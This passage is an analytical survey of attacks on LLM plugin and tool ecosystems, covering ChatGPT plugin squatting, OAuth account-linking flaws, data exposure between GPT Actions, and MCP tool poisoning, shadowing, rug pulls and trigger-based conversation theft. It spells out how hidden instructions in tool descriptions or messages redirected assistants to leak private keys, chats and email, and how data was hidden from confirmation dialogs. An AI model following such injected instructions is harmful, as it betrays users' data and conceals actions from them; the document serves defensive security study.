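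The tone of a description is also a poor guide to whether ChatGPT will override a user's instructions. Expedia's description was the pushiest in the study, but ChatGPT overrode no instruction because the researchers had expressed no preference among the three travel plugins. One accurate word in Lexi Shopper's description led ChatGPT to call the plugin against the user's express wishes.

A better test is probably whether the plugin's effect fits what the user asked for. Sending Jio a request that named Tira fails this test, whatever Jio's developers intended. So does AMZPRO's effect on conversations that had nothing to do with Amazon. The researchers similarly say that an AMZPRO instruction might be fine while the user is working with the plugin but should not persist when she isn't. Expedia is a closer call. Someone who enables three travel plugins may want to compare them, and an instruction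 to always use one of them takes that choice away, whereas a plain list of Expedia's services would not. The copied Upskillr can be identified by checking which developer owns the name, without judging any wording.

The problem with this test is that it depends on how the model reacts. A developer can write a description in good faith and find that ChatGPT applies it too widely, as may have happened to AMZPRO's developer, and a new version of the model may respond differently to the same words. OpenAI, unlike a single developer, can test descriptions against each other because it has all of them and controls the model. It would have needed to run such tests every time a plugin joined the store.

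### OpenAI's answer

Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI said the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that they believed the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk, and that OpenAI should seriously consider them. They also reported faults in the model itself, such as made-up results and ignored instructions, through a separate channel that OpenAI had suggested.

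Some of this disagreement may come down to what "the platform" means. If OpenAI meant only its own computers, its answer was defensible, because nothing in the study involved breaking into them. Most of the harm would have fallen on others. Trip.com and Klook missed out on requests, and a user's password could end up with a company that makes PDFs. But AMZPRO is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's answer under any definition, because one developer's text changed how ChatGPT itself behaved towards a user who had not called on that developer's plugin.

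The separate channel for model faults is also a problem because the source of a fault can be unclear. When a request for Tira goes to Jio, Jio's description may be too broad or ChatGPT may not have followed the user's instructions. It could easily be both. If a company sends plugin problems to one team and model problems to another, neither team may consider this its job.

Plugin developers could not always fix the problem either. When the researchers contacted the developers of the plugins they had examined, they learned that at least one had already reported the situation to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it. OpenAI had not fixed it, and the study records no fix for any of the examples here.

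OpenAI's existing rules did little to stop these attacks. The confirmation rule didn't help, because neither shopping advice from the wrong plugin nor a reply in the wrong language changes the user's data. The June advice about trusted tools didn't help users choose between two identical entries in the store.

### Sandboxes and what they would cost

The researchers recommend that platforms trust plugins as little as possible, and take most of their remedies from phones and web browsers. The platform could host the plugins' code itself and review every update before users get it. This would suit a small utility better than a plugin like Expedia's, which has to fetch prices from the company's servers. The platform could also make plugins request permission for the data they use, as phones require of apps.

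The researchers' most far-reaching proposal is to run each plugin in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that keeps it from seeing or affecting the rest of the system. Browsers isolate websites in a similar way, but let pages from different sites communicate through cross-document messaging, which allows the receiving page to check where a message came from. The researchers want the same for plugins, with a clearly defined protocol for what may pass between sandboxes.

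They do not work out how this would have changed each of their examples, but the effects would probably have been uneven:

| Example | With each plugin in its own sandbox |
|---|---|
| AMZPRO | The instruction to use English would apply only while AMZPRO was working. |
| Magic | The user's health problems would stay outside unless the protocol let them through. |
| PDF Exporter | The user wants to export the whole conversation, so the platform would have to warn her about the password or remove it. |
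| Expedia, Jio and Lexi Shopper | Little would change, because ChatGPT would still have to compare descriptions to choose a plugin. |
| Upskillr | Nothing would change, because the user picks the copy in the store. |

Sandboxes are good at keeping data and instructions apart once the platform knows which plugin to use. Squatting happens earlier, when some part of the system has to read every plugin's claims about itself, and a developer can write those claims to influence that part. The researchers mostly identify the problem and call for less ambiguous language-based interfaces. They say removing exact duplicates would be trivial, but they expect squatting in general to be even harder to deal with on LLM platforms than on the web.

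Isolating plugins makes it harder for them to work together. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that running them all in one conversation lets them "synergize well", and they want to keep that benefit while reducing unnecessary exposure. In the picnic example, the mail plugin would find Anna's message in its own sandbox and pass only "Henley" and "Saturday" to the weather plugin, which would not see the rest of the email.

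That works because a place and a day are easy to define in advance. With hundreds of plugins, nobody can define a format for every pair a user might want to combine. A protocol that allows free text is more flexible, but an instruction hidden in Anna's email could pass through with the data. If the platform asks the user each time, she faces the same interruptions as under Rehberger's proposal.

The researchers pursued the idea further with two colleagues in *SECGPT* (Wu, Roesner et al.). The paper proposes an architecture that runs each app in isolation, on the grounds that assistants now resemble earlier computing platforms before those had enough separation between apps and the system.

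## Account-linking flaws in ChatGPT plugins, and data shared between GPT Actions

Sandboxes would not stop an attacker who gets in through the sign-in process. In 2023 Salt Labs, the research team of an API security vendor, found three ways to do that with ChatGPT plugins. Carmel (2024) describes all three in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites*. One added a hostile plugin alongside the victim's other plugins, and the other two barely involved the language model.

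### What the state value does

To install a plugin that needed an account, a user linked ChatGPT to that account through OAuth. Done correctly, the linking goes like this:

1. The user clicks to install the plugin. ChatGPT generates a long random string, the *state value*, and remembers that it belongs to this user's browser session.
2. ChatGPT sends her browser to the plugin's website. The link carries the state value and a return address, which is a page on ChatGPT's own site reserved for that plugin.
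3. She signs in and approves the connection.
4. The plugin's website generates a secret code that stands for her account. It sends her browser to the return address with the code and the unchanged state value.
5. ChatGPT checks that the state value is the one it gave this browser. If so, it uses the code to connect to her account with the plugin, which completes the installation.

The code only identifies an account with the plugin, so the state value is needed to show that the person whose browser delivered the code had asked to install anything. An attacker can get a victim to open a link the attacker wrote, but can't include the right state value without being able to predict it.

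### A plugin installed by clicking a link

ChatGPT did use a state value, but it wasn't random, and an attacker could guess it. The attacker would write a plugin, start installing it in his own ChatGPT account, and stop at step 4, once he had a code. He would then send the victim a link to the plugin's return address with his code in it. The link pointed to ChatGPT's real domain, so checking the address would not have revealed the attack. When the victim clicked the link, ChatGPT completed the installation as if she had started it, without asking her.

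This is a form of cross-site request forgery that uses the attacker's credentials instead of the victim's. Rehberger's web page used the victim's own access to her mailbox, whereas this attack connects her to the plugin as the attacker. This is dangerous because anything ChatGPT then sends to the plugin goes to a server that the attacker runs. Carmel writes that many OAuth developers see no danger in this kind of forgery and don't protect against it.

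The attacker in this case is the plugin's developer, whose text enters the shared context through the plugin's description. Carmel suggests that the developer could use this text to instruct ChatGPT to forward almost everything in the chat. The developer would receive the data only if ChatGPT called the plugin. That data could include what other plugins had returned, such as the contents of an email, which makes this a cross-plugin attack.

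Carmel does not report how reliably ChatGPT would have followed such a description. It is also unclear whether the victim would have had to turn the new plugin on. According to a guide from MIT Sloan, users chose up to three installed plugins for each session. A plugin the victim left off would presumably not have been in the context.

The flaw was in ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to fix it. Yaniv Balmas, head of research at Salt Labs, confirmed the fix in TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*. Running each plugin in its own sandbox would have kept the malicious plugin away from other plugins' data, but it would still have been in the victim's account and received whatever ChatGPT sent it.

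### PluginLab and Kesem AI

Developers had used the PluginLab framework to build dozens of plugins, including AskTheCode, which answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories. When a user installed AskTheCode, it opened an account for her on its own site and stored her GitHub credentials there. Her browser then sent PluginLab's server a request for the code that ChatGPT needed, identifying her by a member ID.

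The server did not check who was requesting a code, so anyone who sent it a member ID received that member's code. The IDs were easy to find because each was the SHA-1 hash of the member's email address, which anyone with the address can compute. PluginLab's server would also return the ID to anyone who supplied the email address.

An attacker who knew a victim's email address could therefore start installing AskTheCode in his own ChatGPT account, replace his ID with the victim's in the request, and pass the resulting code to ChatGPT. Carmel's screenshot shows an attacker's ChatGPT reading a private file from the victim's GitHub.

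The attack required no click from the victim and did not involve the victim's own ChatGPT, whereas in the attack on Chat with Code, a web page had to steer the victim's model. A random state value would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker was completing an installation he had started himself. He could also have bypassed ChatGPT and sent his questions directly to the plugin.

Charts by Kesem AI had a different fault, in how it handled the return address from step 2. A plugin's website should send the code only to the page that ChatGPT has reserved for that plugin, but Kesem AI's site sent it to whatever address the link contained. An attacker could take a normal sign-in link, replace the return address with his own server's, and send the link to a victim. If the victim clicked it, Kesem AI's site would send the attacker the code for her account.

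Carmel found the same fault in several other plugins. Some of them checked only the domain of the return address. Every plugin's return page was on ChatGPT's domain, with the plugin's identifier later in the address, so an attacker could substitute his own plugin's identifier and collect the code. In this variant the attacker does use one plugin to steal from another, but the theft happens during sign-in, before the model has read anything.

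| Flaw | Who had to fix it | What the victim had to do | What the attacker gained | Would separate contexts have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable state value | OpenAI | Click a link | A plugin of his own in her ChatGPT | Partly |
| Unchecked member ID | PluginLab | Nothing | Her account with the plugin, and through it her GitHub | No |
| Unchecked return address | Kesem AI and other developers | Click a link | Her account with the plugin | No |

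Web developers had known about faults like the last two long before ChatGPT. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst who spoke to TechTarget, called the unchecked return address "a well-trod problem" that one should expect with any new technology. Plugins made the consequences worse, since a small developer's site might have access to thousands of people's code or mail. Carmel also held OpenAI partly responsible, because its instructions for developers explained how to set up the sign-in without stressing that they must check the return address.

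Salt Labs found the flaw in ChatGPT on 25 June 2023 and sent OpenAI the details on 10 July. It found the other two in September and reported them to PluginLab and Kesem AI that month. All three companies had fixed their flaws by 27 February 2024, when Salt Labs sent them a draft report. It published its findings on 13 March, six days before OpenAI stopped new plugin installations.

Salt Security (2024), the parent company of Salt Labs, said in its press release that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. This is fairly weak reassurance, because its researchers would probably not have seen an attack on someone else's servers. PluginLab, which was in a better position to know, told Salt Labs that an internal investigation had found no compromised user data.

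### What changed with Actions

Custom GPTs and their Actions were already replacing plugins. Carmel considered them a significant improvement that dealt with most of the problems, and singled out the warning that ChatGPT now showed each time before sending data to an outside company. Balmas told TechTarget that GPTs were better secured than plugins "but definitely not hermetic". Salt Labs had already found flaws in GPTs with a similar impact, but he would not give details before OpenAI had a chance to fix them.

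*ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reports another ordinary web flaw, which OpenAI patched after a researcher showed that it could expose internal data, and potentially credentials, from the company's cloud servers.

Plugin developers had kept their plugins' descriptions on their own servers. *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (Jaff, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI now required GPTs and Actions to keep their specifications on OpenAI's servers. This made it harder for an Action's developer to change the text in the model's context unnoticed. The Action's results still came from the developer's server, so they could change at any time.

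Users chose which plugins shared a context, but a GPT's builder chooses which Actions do. Jaff and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface did not show users which Actions a GPT contained. The warning that Carmel praised covers only the Action about to receive data, not the others whose descriptions the model has already read.

### How many GPTs combined Actions

Jaff and colleagues, who include Iqbal from the plugin study, collected 119,274 GPTs and 2,596 distinct Actions from 13 sources between 8 February and 3 May 2024. Most of the sources were unofficial lists, because OpenAI offered no way to download its catalogue. ChatGPT had more than 3 million GPTs at the time, so the sample covered at most 4% of them. It probably over-represents GPTs that somebody wanted the public to find.

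Only 4.6% of the GPTs used Actions. Of those, 90.9% had one Action, 6.6% had two, 1.2% had three and 1.3% had between four and ten. When a GPT had more than one, the Actions often belonged to the same online service, but in 55.3% of these GPTs they connected to different services. By these percentages, about 500 GPTs in the sample combined Actions, and roughly 275 of them connected to more than one service. Attacks between Actions were therefore possible in far fewer GPTs than the size of the catalogue suggests.

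Outside text can reach an Action even in a GPT that has only one. OpenAI's own web browser was switched on in 92.3% of all the GPTs, probably because the GPT editor selected it by default. A hostile page opened in the browser could add instructions to the model's context telling it to call the GPT's only Action.

The most common third-party Actions were webPilot, which appeared in 6.06% of the GPTs with Actions, and Zapier, in 5.65%. Rehberger had combined the same two services to steal an email.

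Zapier's Action could load thousands of other Actions while running, so a count of the Actions listed in a GPT can understate how many the model could use.

### What one Action could learn from another

An Action's specification describes its inputs in plain language. To estimate how much data Actions might expose to each other, the researchers first used GPT-4 to sort these descriptions into standard types, such as email address or approximate location. They then drew a graph in which each point was an Action and a line joined two Actions that appeared in the same GPT. An Action's *indirect exposure* was the set of data types that its neighbours requested but it did not.

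Five Actions had the most shared appearances:

| Action | What it offered | Data types it asked for | Further types its neighbours asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| webPilot | Reading web pages | 7 | 22 |
| AdIntelli | Advertising | 2 | 19 |
| Link Reader | Reading links | 7 | 14 |
| Zapier | Links to other applications | 5 | 20 |
| Gapier | A collection of services for GPTs | 12 | 6 |

The study's best-known result is that sharing a GPT with other Actions exposed Actions to as much as 9.5 times more data. This figure is the 19 additional data types AdIntelli was exposed to, divided by the two it collected itself. The ratio is large partly because AdIntelli requested only the GPT's name and description and some keywords from the chat. The 19 types are also a total across all the GPTs where AdIntelli appeared alongside other Actions, so they may not all have appeared in any one conversation.

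Averaged over all data types, exposure rose by only 2.3%. Including the neighbours' neighbours, it rose by 4.3%, though data could reach them only if the Action in between passed it on. Password exposure rose by only 0.7%, but OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords, and at least 1% of the GPTs with Actions collected them anyway.

All of these figures describe potential exposure, because Jaff and colleagues compared specifications and did not run the GPTs to see whether one Action received another's data. They write that Actions in a GPT have "unrestrained access" to each other's data because ChatGPT does not isolate them, but it is the model that has this access. For AdIntelli to learn an email address that another Action had collected, the model would have to include it in a request to AdIntelli.

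That could easily happen, since ChatGPT had already sent PDF Exporter a password this way. But the figure of 9.5 is better read as an upper limit on what AdIntelli might have received than as an estimate of what it actually received.

An honest company might want such data for advertising. AdIntelli and webPilot appeared together in 13 GPTs, and AdIntelli appeared with an Action that collected analytics in three GPTs, which may overlap with the 13. The researchers compared this to the web, where advertising and tracking services often load together. They could not tell whether any Action was tracking users across GPTs.

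Users had little chance of finding this out. OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action but not for the GPT as a whole, and only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed the data they collected. Some of the policies were empty files, and a few were single-pixel images.

The researchers also investigated why 175 GPTs with Actions had disappeared during the study. They attributed nine removals to prompt injection or redirection and two to impersonation. One GPT appeared to represent booking.com but served content from amadeus.com. OpenAI did not publish its reasons, so these are the researchers' judgements. They still suggest that some builders had tried methods from the earlier plugin attacks and that OpenAI had caught a few of them.

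### Actions in late 2026

Existing GPTs can still use Actions, but according to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, a GPT can't use both Actions and apps at once. A builder therefore can't put their own Action in the same GPT as an app connected to the user's mailbox. According to the same page, ChatGPT may ask users to approve an Action before it runs, and workspace administrators can limit which domains Actions may contact. The page doesn't describe any isolation between two Actions in the same GPT.

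The barrier around apps may have a gap. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that each conversation with a GPT starts without the user's saved memory or earlier chats. On the web, however, a user can type @ to bring a GPT into an existing conversation, which "keeps its current context". If the user has just used a mail app in that conversation, the messages it returned would presumably still be in the context when the GPT's Action runs. Nobody appears to have tested this publicly.

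Some evidence suggests that Action results don't always stay in the context. In July 2026, a developer reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* that a GPT could no longer use an Action's result after the user sent another message. The developer described this as a fault that had broken a working product, and asked OpenAI whether results were supposed to remain available. Even if OpenAI intended the change, data could still pass between two Actions that the model calls while answering the same message.

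Some business and government workspaces can keep their GPTs until 11 February 2027, two months after the standard retirement date. Actions will not transfer automatically to the new plugins. Builders will often have to recreate them as supported connectors or MCP servers, according to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026). A plugin can bundle several apps, as OpenAI explains, so its author may again choose which outside services share a context. With MCP, the tool descriptions again come from the developer's server.

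## MCP servers that change how other servers' tools are used

An MCP server can send an assistant new tool descriptions each time they connect. On 1 April 2025, about four months after Anthropic published the protocol, the security company Invariant Labs showed that one server's descriptions could change how an assistant used another server's tools. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term *tool poisoning* for the general method of hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. Many assistants showed users only a simplified description, while the model read the full one.

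### An adding tool that redirected email

Invariant Labs wrote a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor. Besides the numbers, the tool accepted a free-text note. The tool's description instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer before using the tool and put their contents in the note. One file held a private key for logging in to other machines. The other was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often includes credentials for them. The description also instructed the model not to mention the files and to explain the mathematics of addition instead. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read both files and passed their contents to the server.

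That attack works only if the malicious tool runs, because the stolen data leaves as one of the tool's inputs. The company's other experiment did not require this. In that experiment, Cursor also had a trusted server with a tool for sending email, and the malicious adding tool's description was mostly about the email tool. It gave a made-up technical reason why all email had to go to one address, with the real recipient named in the body. It added that the application would crash otherwise and that the user did not need to be told. When the user asked Cursor to email someone at a different address, Cursor sent the message to the attacker's address.

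Invariant Labs called this *tool shadowing*. The attacker, who is either the adding tool's developer or someone who has taken over the developer's server, puts instructions in the tool's description. The adding tool never has to run, because its description is already in the context when the user asks to send an email. The model reads that description alongside the mail company's own, and has no firm rule that only the mail company may explain how the mail tool works.

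The trusted mail tool also sends the data to the attacker, who needs only a mailbox to receive it. In Rehberger's 2023 attack, WebPilot had to open an address on the attacker's server. Here, the attacker's MCP server receives only the routine request for its list of tools, and the user's log shows only calls to the mail tool. According to Invariant Labs, the changed recipient appeared in the log only in the details of the call.

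The attacker has to know which tool to write about. The researchers had set up both servers, so they knew the mail tool's name as Cursor presented it to the model and used it in the description. A real attacker would have to guess what else a user had installed. The tool names of popular servers are public, so one description could cover several of them, but instructions about many other companies' tools would look strange to anyone who read them.

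### A server that waited for its second launch

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack on a real server, whatsapp-mcp, which lets an assistant search the user's WhatsApp messages and send new ones. The attack came from a second server, whose only tool returned a "fact of the day".

The attacker's server sent a harmless one-line description on its first launch, when the user was deciding whether to approve it. From the second launch on, it sent a description with instructions about WhatsApp's tool for sending messages. Invariant Labs calls such a change a *rug pull*.

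| Step | What happened | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user installed the attacker's server and approved its tool | A description of a tool that fetches a random fact |
| 2 | The server started again and sent the new description | No notice of the change |
| 3 | The model listed her WhatsApp chats while helping with something else | Ordinary use of the WhatsApp tool |
| 4 | She asked for a message to a friend, and the model put the attacker's number in place of the friend's and added the chat list to the text | A request to approve a short message to a phone number |
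| 5 | She approved it, and the WhatsApp tool sent it | A successful call to a tool she trusted |

The fact-of-the-day tool never ran. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the message was addressed to the attacker's number and WhatsApp delivered it there.

The company writes that the attack could take the user's "entire WhatsApp chat history when in context". The condition "when in context" matters because the new description asked only for the result of an earlier call that lists chats. If the user had not had the assistant look at her chats in that conversation, the attacker would have got the new message and little else. The attacker could also have forwarded her message to the friend to make the theft harder to notice, but the experiment did not include this.

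In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs wrote that neither Claude nor Cursor notified users when a server changed its tools. A server could also change them for just one user, which would make the attack hard to trace because a researcher who installed the same server might see only the harmless description.

ChatGPT plugins could change in the same way, but OpenAI had at least reviewed them. A user who installs an MCP server from a code-sharing site may be its only reviewer. Willison (2025) thought this part of the problem was solvable and, in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, recommended that assistants show users the original description and alert them if it changes. That would expose a change made at the second launch, but it wouldn't stop a user from approving a description that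 was malicious from the start.

### Why sandboxing the server's code does not help

The fact-of-the-day server did not need to open the user's files or contact other computers, which are actions a sandbox could block. Its code returned a fixed sentence about an early computer virus and answered the assistant's requests for its list of tools. The model carried out the attack using the WhatsApp tool. A sandbox could stop this only by preventing the server from describing its tools, and then the assistant couldn't use the server.

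The sandboxes that Iqbal and colleagues proposed for plugins would give more protection if they separated the text the model reads as well as the code that runs. The model would then handle the WhatsApp request without the fact-of-the-day tool's description in its context.

One participant in *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* objected that the attacks were a roundabout way of doing something easy. A server installed on the user's computer runs with the user's permissions, so a developer who wants the user's private key can have the server read the file directly instead of tricking a model into fetching it. The same objection applies to any code editor add-on.

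Others replied that many servers run on someone else's computer and can reach the user's files only through her assistant. Another reply used the example of a weather tool. A user who lets her assistant read her key may accept that risk without realising that she has also given the weather company a way to get the key.

The objection is a good one against the private key experiment if the server runs locally and without restrictions. The obvious remedy in that case is a sandbox. But even if the user sandboxes the server, or the developer runs it remotely, its tool description is still in the context and can still lead the assistant to redirect the user's email. Beurer-Kellner made a similar point in the discussion, writing that the security problem was not a matter of isolating servers from each other.

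### What the confirmation dialog showed

Cursor and Claude Desktop both asked the user to confirm a tool call before running it. In the WhatsApp experiment, Cursor's dialog named the message-sending tool and showed a recipient and the text "Hi". The user had just asked to send a message, so she had no reason to suspect the request itself, unlike the mailbox request that Zapier's confirmation was meant to catch.

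Two details in the dialog should have alerted the user, and Invariant Labs explains why she could miss both. One was the recipient, which appeared as a raw phone number. People mostly look up their friends by name, so few could tell whether an unfamiliar number belongs to one of them. Cursor presumably had no better way to display it, because it uses the same dialog for every tool and can't identify which fields are phone numbers.

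The stolen chats were in the message field, after "Hi" and a long run of spaces that the attacker had specified in the tool description. Cursor kept the message on a single line and hid the scrollbar, so the chats were out of view to the right. In the experiment with the private key, the dialog had shown only a short summary of the call, and even the expanded view left out the key.

Willison asked the makers of assistants not to hide scrollbars. He also suggested that they treat the specification's recommendations on human approval as requirements. Neither change would stop a more careful attacker, who could have the model encode the chats first, so that the user would see all of the text but couldn't tell what it contained. According to the security vendor Adversa AI, a later dialog, used to install servers in Cursor 3.9.8, could also push the end of a command out of view.

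Reading the tool's description is a partial alternative to reading each call, but a description can contain hidden instructions. Embrace The Red's *MCP* describes a tool for fetching a message of the day, whose description includes instructions written in Unicode tags, characters that the model can read but most programs don't display. The description looked normal when Rehberger inspected it in Claude Desktop. When he asked for the message of the day, Claude called a different tool first, following the invisible instructions.

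Claude still asked for permission before each of those calls, which Rehberger thought made large-scale attacks much harder. Claude did not ask before using Anthropic's own tools, such as search.

### The attack from a WhatsApp message

On 9 April, Willison asked what would happen if someone sent the user a WhatsApp message containing such instructions. The same day, Invariant Labs added an experiment to its post that answered his question. The experiment used only Cursor and whatsapp-mcp, without the malicious server, and the attacker needed only the user's phone number.

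The instructions arrived in a tool result when the model listed the user's chats, which included the attacker's message. They again told the model to change the recipient of the next message and hide extra text in it, this time the phone numbers of her recent contacts. Cursor leaked the numbers. There was no malicious tool to call or review, and the trusted WhatsApp server both delivered the instructions and sent the data.

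The text from the first WhatsApp experiment did not work unchanged. WhatsApp's tool returns chats as structured data, with each message inside quotation marks and followed by fields such as the last sender. The researchers began their message by copying the characters that normally end such a record, so that the instructions after them would seem to be outside the message. They compare this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database code into a web form, shaped to fit the command around it.

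Even then, they found this route slightly harder than using a tool description. They hypothesize that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than descriptions, perhaps because of training in an *instruction hierarchy*, which teaches a model whose instructions take priority in a conflict. They also suggest that results are less prominent in the context. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish them from a third: the message, unlike the description, had to break out of a data format. They also don't report how many attempts failed for either route.

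If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for MCP, because installing a server is enough to give its developer the more authoritative position. Beurer-Kellner explained in *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* why assistants cannot ignore all outside instructions. For example, a user who asks an assistant to install a software library wants it to follow the library author's installation instructions. Another participant answered that the assistant should treat such text as information about how to reach the user's goal, and never as a new goal.

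This distinction is sensible, and an ideal assistant would probably make it, but the wording of the attack texts makes it hard to apply. In both the email and WhatsApp experiments, the attacker presented the changed recipient as a technical detail needed for the message to arrive. A model that accepted this explanation would treat the change as part of carrying out the user's request.

### Line jumping

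Trail of Bits, a security firm, published an attack of the same kind later that month and called it *line jumping*, because the attacker's text takes effect before the user approves a call. The firm's *Jumping the line* (2025) describes a tool that supposedly provided information about the user's computer. The tool's description contained the false claim that the computer ran an unusual operating system, almost identical to Linux, that required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix was itself a command that let anyone with an account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder.

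The researchers included sample questions in the tool's description. The model was supposed to call the tool for some questions and only apply the story about the prefix for others. According to Trail of Bits, the assistants and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other MCP tools. The malicious tool did not have to run, and its developer did not have to know any other tool's name, because the false story applied to every command.

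The firm argues that this breaks two promises of MCP: that a tool can do harm only after the user has agreed to call it, and that the assistant keeps servers apart so that a malicious one can't affect the rest. MCP does keep the servers' connections separate, and the servers in these experiments never exchanged a message. Instead, the model read text from one server and acted on it through another server's tool.

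The firm's claim that a malicious server can "completely bypass" the consent protection is a little too strong. The altered command still goes through a trusted tool, and an assistant that asks the user before every call will ask about that one. But the user is never asked about the malicious server, so she has to notice the attack in a request that appears to come from a tool she trusts.

Trail of Bits gives two reasons to expect she won't. Cursor and other code editors let users turn off confirmation for commands, and people tend to ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well. Someone new to Linux can't tell that a prefix is out of place, especially if it appears in front of every command.

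The firm also lists attacks that it does not demonstrate. A tool description might instruct the model to put subtle security holes in the code it writes, or to leave certain warnings out of its summaries. These attacks would be hard to catch by checking tool calls, because the harm would be in the assistant's reply and no tool would have to run.

### A tool that waited for "thank you"

Trail of Bits' next post, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, shows how a tool's description can be used to collect whole conversations. The tool was disguised as a spellchecker that also checked for legal compliance. Its description instructed the model to call the tool as soon as the words "thank you" appeared anywhere in the conversation, and to send it everything up to that point, including what other tools had returned.

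Unlike the email and WhatsApp attacks, this one needs the malicious tool to run, because the assistant passes the conversation to it as input. PDF Exporter received whole conversations the same way in 2023, but its users had asked for a PDF. In this attack, a polite remark from the user is enough to trigger the tool.

Trail of Bits explains that having the model wait for the trigger, instead of sending every message as it arrives, keeps the attack hidden for longer. Getting a malicious server into people's assistants can take a lot of work, and a single researcher who notices it can ruin the operation. The firm compares this to the XZ Utils backdoor, which someone inserted bit by bit into widely used free software over almost two years. The attacker can also use the trigger to pick out valuable data. Instead of "thank you", the description could have the model look for a number formatted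 like a bank account number, or a string that looks like a key to a company's cloud servers.

The firm considers this a better attack than taking over the computer, because it is less noticeable and the conversation may be more valuable than the machine. But the user could still notice it, because the call appears in her log, and an assistant that asks for confirmation would ask her to approve sending a long text to a spellchecker she had not used. If the dialog displayed the text, she would be more likely to notice this than a wrong phone number.

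The description applied the trigger to tool results as well as the user's own words, so an email that ended with "thank you" would also set off the attack. This would happen often in an ordinary mailbox, and the attack would lose much of the stealth that the trigger was meant to provide.

### What the demonstrations can establish

Neither company reports a success rate. Invariant Labs shows screenshots of attacks that worked in Cursor, but doesn't say which model Cursor was running or how many attempts failed. Trail of Bits names only one of the assistants it tested. It's therefore unclear how reliably the email attack works, or how much the researchers had to adjust the wording before it did. Other researchers later measured success rates for attacks of this kind.

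A single successful attack in Cursor is enough to show that MCP does not by itself prevent one server's description from redirecting another server's tool. The companies' broader statements need more support. The first notification lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier among the providers susceptible to the attack, but both of its experiments used Cursor. Testing the suggestion that descriptions work better than messages would also require counting how often each succeeds.

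Both companies had security products to sell. Invariant Labs advertised its security platform and a scanner for MCP servers in the WhatsApp post. Trail of Bits released its own protection against line jumping three months after describing the attack. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents a program that sits between the assistant and a server and blocks any description the user has not approved. A company in this position has more reason to publish the attempts that worked and call the problem critical than to report that a model refused nine times out of ten.

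The results may still be true, and other people can check them because both companies published their attack texts. Rehberger used a tool's description to control the answer to "What is 1+1?" in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and he shows a similar result with a ChatGPT Action in Embrace The Red. This supports Willison's view that the weakness exists wherever a model with tools reads untrusted text, and isn't inherent to MCP. But a wrong answer to a sum is harmless, and a model that follows an instruction to give one might still refuse to give away someone's email.

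In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) report a more direct check from November 2025, in which they ran a version of the adding tool in seven assistants. They replaced the private key with a dummy file and kept most of the original description. Cursor read both files and passed them on through the extra input, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Claude Desktop and the coding assistants Cline and Continue refused. The other three, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow, had some restrictions on files but gave an incomplete view of what the tool received.

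The three that refused all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Huang and colleagues attribute most of this protection to the model's training. Claude Code ran the same model but did worse, so the application around the model seems to matter too. Cursor used several models on its default setting, and the study can't show how much of its failure was due to them.

The study reports a single verdict for each assistant and attack, so it has no success rates either. It tested only the version of the adding tool that has to run, and did not repeat the email experiment. A model might be more likely to refuse an instruction to read a private key than one about the address on an email. The refusals are therefore encouraging about theft from files but provide little evidence about tool shadowing.

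### How vendors responded

Neither Anthropic nor Cursor appears to have responded publicly to Invariant Labs at the time. Rehberger had told Anthropic about invisible instructions in tool descriptions a few weeks before he published his post. He writes in Embrace The Red that the company had told him only that it could reproduce the problem. More than a year earlier, he had reported that Claude obeyed invisible text in general, and Anthropic had not considered it a security vulnerability.

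In *Enhance MCP and Native Tool Security*, a user on Cursor's forum summarised both of Invariant Labs' posts. The user asked Cursor to scan descriptions when a server connects and again before each call, and to offer a marketplace of vetted servers. The user also mentioned sandboxing, but conceded that it might not stop sophisticated attacks.

The developer of whatsapp-mcp could not fix the problem alone, because the server had worked as designed. The installation instructions in *WhatsApp MCP* now include a warning that an injection could lead to the loss of private data and that many other MCP servers have the same risk.

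Cursor did fix a related flaw that summer. A software project can include a file that lists the MCP servers Cursor should start and the commands for starting them. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once and then remembered only its name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that anyone who could edit a shared project could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with one that gave them control of the user's computer. The researchers, who were from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released an update on 29 July.

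Since that update, any change to the file, even an added space, triggers a new approval request. This closes the gap for the commands that start a server. However, the fact-of-the-day server kept the same command and changed the description it sent after starting. Charikov and colleagues do not report testing whether Cursor now prompts for approval when a description changes.

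## Tools that insert themselves before or after another tool

The malicious descriptions from Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits gave the model orders about other tools, which would probably have seemed odd to someone who read a description in full. An attacker can also reach another tool's data with a description that reads like ordinary documentation. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes hostile tools that offer to prepare a popular tool's input or check its output. A model that selects the popular tool also calls the hostile one, because it seems to be part of the task.

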